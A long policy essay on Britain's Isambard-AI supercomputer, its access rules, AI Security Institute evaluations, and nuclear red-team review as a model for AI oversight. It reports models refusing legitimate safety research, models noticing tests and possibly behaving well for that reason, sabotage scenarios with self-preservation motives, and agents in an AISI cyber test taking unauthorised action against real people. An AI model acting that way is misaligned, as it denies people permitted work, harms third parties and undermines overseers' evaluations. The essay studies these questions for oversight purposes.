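Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, according to the government's guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Venado, at Los Alamos, uses the same type of chip but has fewer than half as many. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later.

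The money came from the Treasury through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The grant, described in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, pays the university to buy, install and run the machine from October 2023 to December 2029, with a possible extra year. The published terms do not name a legal owner, but the university presumably holds title because it bought the hardware.

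Control of the computing time matters more here than ownership. According to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025), a talk by a member of the Isambard team, the science department allocated most of that time in June 2025 and the university had 5%. UKRI handles applications on the department's behalf (UKRI, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, 2025).

Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that also includes Dawn and the newer Zenith, both at Cambridge. An official evaluation that Salmon summarises counted 414 projects from 43 universities in AIRR's first phase. National facilities provide just under a third of the computing that British academics use for AI, so losing access to them would hurt many university groups.

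### How researchers get time

UKRI measures awards in GPU-hours, meaning one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Route | Who it is for | Size of award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users, and teams testing code before a larger bid | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | No closing date |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 in three months | No closing date |
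| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 in six months | Closed January 16, 2026 |
| AI open access | Researchers and developers from universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1,400,000 in six or 12 months | Closed July 17, 2026 |

UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* gives the figures for the largest route, and a change log for the government page *AI Research Resource* (2026) gives its closing date. These awards provide computing time but no money, so a team must pay its staff from another grant.

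Only one of the four routes, Gateway, has remained open to universities since July. Its limit equals less than two hours on the whole machine, which is plenty for querying an existing model but too little for training even a modest one from scratch.

Safety research has also lost some of its original prominence. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* list "AI safety research" first among the machine's purposes. The open access call instead gave priority to fields such as materials, fusion, medicine and quantum technology. A safety team could perhaps have applied under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", but would have competed with projects that fitted the call more obviously.

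Start-ups are adding to demand for AIRR machines through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also gives companies computing time. In three months the fund received more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could not supply that much in a year even if it ran nothing else. In June 2026 the fund doubled the computing time available to its start-ups. The official evaluation found early signs that capacity was limiting demand.

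### What users agree to

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* are a contract that every user accepts on behalf of their employer. Users may use the machine only for the project they described, which must normally have a UKRI award. They must answer background checks on the project truthfully and move data only to and from approved locations. They must also follow British and American export-control law, so American rules can affect who uses a British university's computer. The terms also warn that special regulations apply to citizens of certain unnamed countries.

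Two other conditions favour independent safety research. Users must share useful results with the public, much as EuroHPC's users must, so a group that found signs of deception in an openly available model would have to report it. The university also claims no rights over users' data or findings.

The terms also forbid research for commercial gain, but the Rapid Access route supports products before they go on sale. Neither document defines where early development ends and commercial use begins.

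The terms require AI users to obey the law and government guidance, but not to test models for dangerous abilities or deception. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits attempts to undermine the centre's security and any use that brings the university into disrepute. A researcher who wanted to watch an AI agent try to escape its restrictions would be wise to get written agreement first. Staff can halt a program to protect the machine or its other users, and the university can close an account it reasonably considers a security risk. The terms do not provide for an appeal.

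### Defence work on a civilian machine

The access terms do not bar defence research, but they exclude work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three classification levels, so secret weapons data cannot go on the machine. Users may process OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material if they add their own protections.

The government has invited defence projects. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for research on Isambard-AI that was open for only a week, listed "AI for defence and national security" among four priorities. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Applicants had to belong to a research group at a university or a public-sector research organisation. A government defence laboratory could presumably have applied on the same terms as a university, but a regiment or an arms company could not.

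Defence researchers on Isambard-AI therefore have to follow civilian rules, the reverse of the arrangement in the Pentagon's computing programme. But a team that processed OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data would want to withhold some findings, and the access terms do not explain how to reconcile that with the duty to share results.

### The AI Security Institute's access

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science department, tests advanced models and funds research on their risks. The grant terms name its predecessor, the Frontier Model Taskforce, as one of the public bodies that the machine should serve. They also allow either the university or the public funder to approve a user, so the government can admit the institute's staff without Bristol's approval. The main condition specific to the institute is that its use of the machine must not lead to commercial outcomes.

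Slides from a cybersecurity workshop, STFC (2024), show that the institute had its own share of the cluster, separate from the national allocation schemes and the university's share. The slides do not give the size of the institute's share. If the arrangement has continued, the institute does not have to compete with fusion or medical projects each time it runs an experiment.

The institute can also share its computing time with others. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) credit the institute with giving them access to Isambard. Most of them work at Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, and one co-author is from AISI and another from OpenAI. The institute can sponsor outside groups that lack a large UKRI award, and it has an interest in finding faults in AI models, but it also decides which groups to help.

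### Two alignment studies that used Isambard

Researchers at Geodesic, again with an AISI co-author, used Isambard for some of the computing in a study of how training text shapes a model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They compared four small language models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights:

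- One learned from ordinary web text.
- Another learned from the same sort of text after the team had removed most discussion of AI.
- A third got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems behaved badly.
- The fourth got a similar amount of text in which AI systems faced the same temptations and behaved well.

The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. On the scenarios that matched the synthetic documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with extra bad examples and 9% for the one with extra good examples. On a separate set of scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

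Much of the benefit remained after the kind of further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The method lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

A two-way choice is a crude measure, and 45% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too small to carry out complicated deception. Still, the drop to 9% is far too large to be due to chance. The experiment depended on control over all the training text, which outsiders do not get with a company's model. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, twice the Gateway limit. The team released its models, data and tests, so others can check the result.

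O'Brien and colleagues used a much larger model, an openly available one from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters. They first trained it on documents explaining that harmful behaviour belonged only in a marked setting. They then trained it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice in that setting, and tested it without the marker. In one comparison, the rate of bad advice fell from 49% to 21%, and misbehaviour on other kinds of test fell from 41% to 17%.

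These gains did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the harmful training could also bring the bad behaviour back. A simpler method, which openly tells the model during training to give harmful advice, worked at least as well overall. O'Brien and colleagues reported these results and released their materials. A company could have dropped the method without telling anyone, and other researchers might then have wasted computing time on it.

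### Testing models that companies keep closed

Public computers are less useful for testing the leading commercial models, because developers keep the weights and the institute needs their cooperation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how institute staff tested whether four models would sabotage safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. The paper does not mention Isambard-AI, and the models probably ran on their developers' servers.

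Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model acted as the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. Some tasks, such as helping to make its successor less inclined to preserve itself, gave the assistant a possible motive for sabotage. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the task, the threat of replacement and whether the assistant worked alone.

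The tests turned up no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 even refused when one of the institute's own researchers asked it to format some text about the test scenarios.

The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. To make the tests more realistic, the institute compared them with records of its own staff using Claude for programming. On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, but the sabotage scenarios were easier to identify.

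Souly and colleagues published their methods, results and the main weaknesses of the test, but not the full conversations. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on the unreleased model. OpenAI did not give the institute GPT-5's full reasoning, so the testers could not tell how often that reasoning mentioned a possible test.

Like CAISI, the institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the institute cannot block a release it considers unsafe, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access.

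Isambard-AI is too small to remove that dependence. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, and British users lost access to Anthropic's newest models when American export controls took them off the market in June 2026. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build an openly available national model that outsiders will be able to test without a foreign company's consent.

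### From "Safety" to "Security"

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When announcing the new name, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, and a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

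*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the change pushed civil society's concerns out of the institute's remit. That is a fair criticism for people who worry mainly about discrimination, but national security was part of the institute's work from the beginning. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Work on alignment also continued under the new name, as all three of the studies above appeared after the change.

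The institute's ties to intelligence bodies became more visible after an accident in 2026. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. The testers had given AI agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later with a full technical account.

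The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute itself had set the conditions for restarting. In this case, help from an intelligence agency did not stop it from publishing an embarrassing failure, though it has more freedom to disclose its own mistakes than a company's secrets or a weakness that hackers could use.

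### The American pilot for civilian AI research

The closest American equivalent to AIRR is the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched with other agencies and companies in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing public and commercial computers instead of building one large machine. Its first call asked for projects on safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to test models and make sure they meet safety guarantees, so safety researchers had a clearer way to get computing time than AIRR's open access call later gave them. A separate branch, NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supports research on sensitive data that needs privacy protection, such as medical records. It is not a classified network for military models. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run an operations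 centre and turn the pilot into a permanent programme.

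## Whether defence ownership helps or hinders alignment evaluation

Britain's safety institute could publish its alignment tests, but it needed the developers' consent to run them. A defence owner can guard a model well and put pressure on the supplier, but it may keep the results secret or ignore them. No American agency appears to have published an alignment evaluation of a model on a classified cluster. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The laboratories that own El Capitan and Venado have had to judge the safety of these weapons for decades.

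### The case that it helps

Supporters of government control usually argue first that it would protect models from theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect the most advanced models from a determined foreign state, and that the US government would have to lead their development. Better security could also help alignment research, because a company is more likely to share a model's weights with a site that has armed guards and an isolated network than with a university.

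The weapons laboratories' security record is mixed, however. In 1999 President Clinton asked his foreign intelligence advisory board, PFIAB, to review security there. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that investigators had found that foreign citizens, some from countries the government considered sensitive, could still dial into the laboratories' unclassified networks without any monitoring. This is weak evidence about Venado today, because it is more than 25 years old and did not involve the classified networks, but a laboratory's weapons work does not by itself make it secure.

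Staff with clearances can also use test material that outsiders cannot see. A model might be honest about ordinary programming but unreliable about an ageing warhead, and only a cleared specialist could ask about the warhead and recognise a false answer. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) makes a similar case for the NSA, calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models by attacking them, though he writes mainly about hacking and code-breaking. Most published research on deceptive models has come from companies, universities and small non-profit groups, so a defence owner would have to bring in some of those people or train its own.

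A third advantage of a government-led AI project would be the government's power to order the developer to hand over weights, training records and the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI did not give the British testers for GPT-5. But owning the computer does not give the government that power. The government owns Venado, but its rights over OpenAI's o3 depend on a contract that no outsider has seen, and testing under the 2026 executive order is voluntary. Congress would have to write a right of access into law, as it has done for nuclear weapons.

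The weapons laboratories have more than 30 years' experience of assessing nuclear warheads without exploding any. Their experience of drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence would be useful for evaluating a model whose worst behaviour may be rare. However, they have much less experience of testing a system that may change its behaviour to pass the test.

### The case that it hinders

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson opposed merging the West's most ambitious AI efforts into one, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought the effect on security was uncertain. A national project is a much bigger step than a defence-owned cluster, but part of the worry applies to both. When several organisations build and test models, one may notice a fault that another missed. If a single owner controls the model, its users and its evaluators,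 fewer people can spot such faults.

Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot repeat the test. The British institute published enough of its sabotage study for readers to judge its reasons for dismissing the flagged cases. If a classified laboratory dismissed flagged cases as false alarms, readers would have no way to check that decision.

An agency has a conflict of interest when it evaluates models that its own staff use. Los Alamos scientists already rely heavily on o3, and national security agencies are under orders to spread advanced models among their staff. An evaluator who reported that one of these models misled people would be asking colleagues to give up a tool they like and managers to miss an adoption target.

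Defenders of government control can reasonably answer some of these objections. The people who rely on a model have the most to lose if it deceives them, and they see its failures first. A lab may also be more candid about a fault in a secret report than in one that journalists and foreign governments will read. That candour may not lead to action, however, and the nuclear record offers evidence on whether it does.

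### How the weapons laboratories check one another

Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, so each has specialists who can find mistakes in the other's work. Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts. Federal law builds an annual review on this rivalry. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, which reproduces the current statute, the review works as follows:

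1. Each laboratory director assesses the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type for which the laboratory is responsible.
2. A "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories challenges the assessment and gives its findings to the director.
3. By December 1 each director sends a report to the Secretary of Energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. It must summarise and discuss the red team's findings. The commander of US Strategic Command, which plans the use of the weapons, reports separately to the Secretary of Defense and the council.
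4. By February 1 the two secretaries pass all the reports to the President "without change", along with any comments of their own.
5. By March 15 the President forwards them to Congress. If the President does not, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by March 30.

NNSA can add a second check, called dual validation, in which a team from the design laboratory not responsible for a warhead does its own calculations and experiments on it. The law entitles this team to all surveillance and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published a director's description of one summer's reviews, which included briefings by a red team from all three laboratories and by separate assessment teams from Livermore.

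GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that "annual certification", the common name for the yearly assessment of warheads, is misleading. A director certifies a warhead once, when it meets its specifications, and the certification lasts until somebody withdraws it or the warhead is retired. Each year, officials assess whether the warhead still meets the original standard and whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to settle any doubt. Each assessment took about 14 months, so consecutive cycles overlapped. An urgent problem would go to the President and Congress immediately, outside the annual process.

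No comparable law gives Livermore the right to examine an AI model that Los Alamos has installed, or stops a department from editing an AI evaluator's findings before they reach Congress. The statute also requires laboratory directors to disclose anything that impaired their ability to judge accurately. Under a similar rule for AI, a laboratory would have to tell Congress if a supplier had refused to let it see a model's reasoning.

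The nuclear system still has gaps. The red team answers to the director whose work it checks. Strategic Command has its own technical advisers, but GAO found that they were mostly retired staff of the laboratories, the armed services and big defence contractors. Everything that goes to the President and Congress must be "in classified form only", so the public gets no annual summary.

### What the Drell panel found in 1990

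The government had tolerated known safety problems for a long time before Congress made the red teams compulsory in its defence act for the 2003 financial year.

In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion in a fire, crash or other abnormal condition be no more than one in a million per warhead per accident. In 1972 Sandia developed electrical safety devices that could meet this standard. They include two switches that only the right signals can close, and a component designed to fail early in a fire so that the weapon cannot go off. The first bomb with these devices entered the stockpile in 1977. At the start of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had them.

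The greatest worry was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that the Air Force kept on bombers ready for take-off. Fire could break out during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft could crash into a loaded bomber beside the runway. Either accident might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Warnings about the missile dated from 1974, and Bob Peurifoy and other engineers at Sandia spent years pressing the government to modify or retire older weapons.

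The argument became public in the spring of 1990. Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May that every weapon was now safe, but the directors of the three laboratories undercut this claim in their testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the SRAM-A would come off alert.

That month, members of the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for an independent review. Drell led it, with John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. Their report for the committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, appeared in December 1990. The panel was concerned that serious issues "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended.

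Two earlier official reviews had already criticised the government's handling of weapons safety. In 1985 a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had started modifying weapons only in 1984, although it had known how to improve them since 1973. In 1988 a review group for the Energy Department warned that attention to safety had waned. The government acted on some of their advice, including the creation of the Nuclear Weapons Council. But the SRAM-A stayed on alert, even though specialists had found the problem and cleared reviewers had told senior officials that the system was too slow.

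The panel put much of the blame on conflicts of interest. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two joint groups that dealt with its safety, and most members usually reported to that service. The Energy Department was supposed to counterbalance the service's influence, but its top nuclear weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years.

Officials could also put performance ahead of safety at the design stage. In 1983 they gave the Navy's new Trident II missile warheads with a conventional explosive that an accident could set off much more easily than the safer alternative. The safer explosive is heavier for the same energy. Using it would have meant slightly smaller nuclear yields, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety benefit too small to justify that. By 1990 the panel was asking whether the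 government should redesign the missile.

One finding was that better computing on the laboratories' own machines had exposed flaws in a test method that specialists trusted. Computers had become at least 100 times more powerful since the 1970s, and over the previous three years weapons scientists had begun to simulate explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The new simulations showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than the designers had believed.

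The panel also acknowledged that no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion and that the government had quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after discovering a serious fault.

### Why that review had an effect

The three physicists had access to classified information. They evidently held clearances, since one section they wrote was classified Secret, and the Energy Secretary had promised full cooperation and named an official to arrange it. They also knew enough to argue with weapon designers on equal terms.

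They also worked for Congress. The Pentagon and the Energy Department could not choose the members or stop the report. The committee that received it helped decide both departments' budgets. The 1985 and 1988 reviewers had reported to the executive branch, which was responsible for the delay.

Most of the conclusions were public. The public text described the safety devices and standards, gave the share of the stockpile with each protection, and listed the missiles that worried the panel. Only the detailed assessment of individual weapons and one appendix stayed secret. In 1991 Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, went further and gave Congress a report with a grade sheet for the stockpile's safety. The journal Science & Global Security reprinted it in *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991).

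The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War, which made it much easier to take a missile off alert. The SRAM-A decision also came before the panel reported, so the credit for it belongs to the laboratory directors, the Senate hearing and the press. Still, the missile had stayed on alert through 16 years of mostly private warnings and came off within weeks of a public hearing. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog that often criticises the laboratory, later judged that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons.

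The panel wanted more than Congress eventually required. It proposed that Los Alamos chair the red team for each Livermore design and Livermore the red team for each Los Alamos design, with no members from the development team. If the two sides could not agree, the red team could go directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted the designers to be required to prove a weapon safe, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. That principle suits alignment evaluation because a model that has passed a few easy tests may not have faced a hard one.

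### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The Claude models in the British study sometimes identified their situation as a possible test, which a warhead cannot do. A red team from Livermore can check another laboratory's physics by repeating a calculation, but no settled theory would let it calculate whether a language model will deceive someone.

Weapon designers also have numerical limits, although the panel admitted that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident. Alignment evaluators have not agreed on how often a model may mislead its users, or how serious a lie has to be before it counts.

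AI models also change much faster than nuclear weapons. The United States had nine types of nuclear weapon in 2007, most of them decades old, and needed 14 months for each annual assessment. AI companies can release a new model or change an existing one every month, and new instructions or tools may alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The Drell panel took about six months, and an AI model might no longer be in use by the end of a review that long. Updates are slower on an isolated network, but Los Alamos could still change the tools around o3 at any time.

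Few people handle nuclear weapons, and they follow strict procedures. But researchers at three laboratories can type almost anything into o3, so it can go wrong in far more ways than a red team could list in advance.

Nuclear review works because Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design warheads, are rivals. That rivalry is also missing for o3, which both laboratories use but neither built, so a Livermore red team would consist of fellow customers. Another AI company would be closer to a rival design laboratory. It would have the skills, but it would also have a commercial reason to find fault, and OpenAI would be unlikely to want to show it the weights.

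Most of these differences strengthen the case for outside reviewers. In a mature science, a dozen specialists from two laboratories may find most of the mistakes, but when nobody yet knows which tests are reliable, having many groups try different ones is more useful. The rapid changes favour permanent on-site staff, though, because a visiting panel cannot examine every new version.

### The dispute over cryptography research

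In December 2026, a defence agency's influence over civilian cryptography research became front-page news. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Much of it depends on problems too hard for any existing computer to solve, and AI models have become good at finding shortcuts.

At first the findings were public. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30 Anthropic published further results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

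OpenAI and Anthropic had also made discoveries that they did not publish. On December 3 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The next day, Faisal (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. VandeHei then reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so the existence and exact terms of the request remain in dispute.

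In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They judged that the public faced no immediate threat and that the government's new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement did not mention a request or a pause.

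The case for caution is serious. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. Banks and governments need time to replace vulnerable systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027.

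The best-known objection came from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publication, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and no country can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within its borders or a few companies. Fortune disclosed beside the article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that connection.

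Her distinction between delaying publication and stopping research is sound, but the officials' fear of theft complicates it. An unpublished attack is dangerous if a spy can copy it, and it would not exist without the research. But a foreign laboratory with a similar model may find the same weakness independently, in which case a pause would only have given defenders less warning. Two American companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too. On balance, this favours continuing the research under tight security, roughly as the joint statement describes.

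Code-breaking is a capability, but the episode still matters for alignment evaluation. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding how well it can break ciphers has to push the model to its real limit to find out, and the NSA reportedly wanted to confine that sort of work to a small team. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, so university cryptographers may find that those models refuse legitimate requests too.

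The NSA owns neither company and needed their cooperation. The owner of a defence cluster could cancel a project's allocation without the researchers' agreement, and they might have no right to explain why. VandeHei also writes that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He still calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check while the findings, the request and the companies' responses are secret.

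Drell knew both sides of this problem. He helped write the harsh review of the laboratories' security, and five years later, in *Interview with Sidney Drell* (Palevsky, 2004), he spoke about the "culture of secrecy" around nuclear weapons and the danger of becoming consumed by security concerns.

### Three remedies compared

| Remedy | What it could catch | What it could miss | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
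| Cleared outside reviewers | Faults in the secret model, and tests that are too easy | Anything a small group of specialists overlooks | The Drell panel |
| Public summaries | Officials who ignore a warning | Errors in the details that stay secret | The panel's public text and Kidder's grades |
| Open replicas of secret tests | Mistakes in the test method | Faults that only the secret copy of the model has | The code for the attack on HAWK |

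Only outside reviewers with clearances could examine a model such as o3 on the network where people use it, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. The Pentagon would choose them under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors, whereas Congress chose the Drell panel. A congressional panel for AI would need a legal right to the weights, the instructions and a sample of real conversations, and its members should not work for the supplier or the laboratory. It would also have to be permanent and meet far more often than twice a year, the schedule the Drell panel suggested for a standing committee on nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is probably finding members, since few alignment researchers have clearances and some would not want one, which can restrict what a person may publish for life.

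Public summaries are easier to produce. A useful one would identify the model version, describe the type of test, and give the number of conversations and the share in which the model misled someone. It would also list any access that the supplier or the laboratory refused, and describe what the laboratory did about the results. Because there would be a temptation to leave out anything embarrassing, the reviewers should write the summary themselves and let security officers remove only genuine secrets. Clinton set a similar standard in 1999, when he asked PFIAB to publish as much of its review as national security allowed.

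An open replica is a public version of a secret test. If the original involves checking calculations about plutonium, the replica could use published data on another metal and keep the same structure, opportunity to cheat and scoring. Researchers could run it on an openly available model, on Tuolumne or a university machine, and publish everything. Outsiders might then find flaws in the test, such as scoring that counts honest mistakes as lies.

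Cryptographers already work this way when they can. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack on HAWK was very easy to verify, because anyone with the code could run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the secret keys in a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

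A replica of the secret test could work perfectly and still measure something different, and only a cleared reviewer could compare the two. Its results also might not apply to the secret model, just as the gains from Geodesic's training method did not carry over reliably between models. Evaluators would also have to withhold some questions from developers.

Universities could start work on replicas immediately, without a new law or a security clearance. Replicas and summaries would be more convincing if a cleared reviewer vouched for them. But relying on cleared reviewers alone would be risky, because officials read the criticisms in the 1985 and 1988 reviews and still left the SRAM-A on alert.
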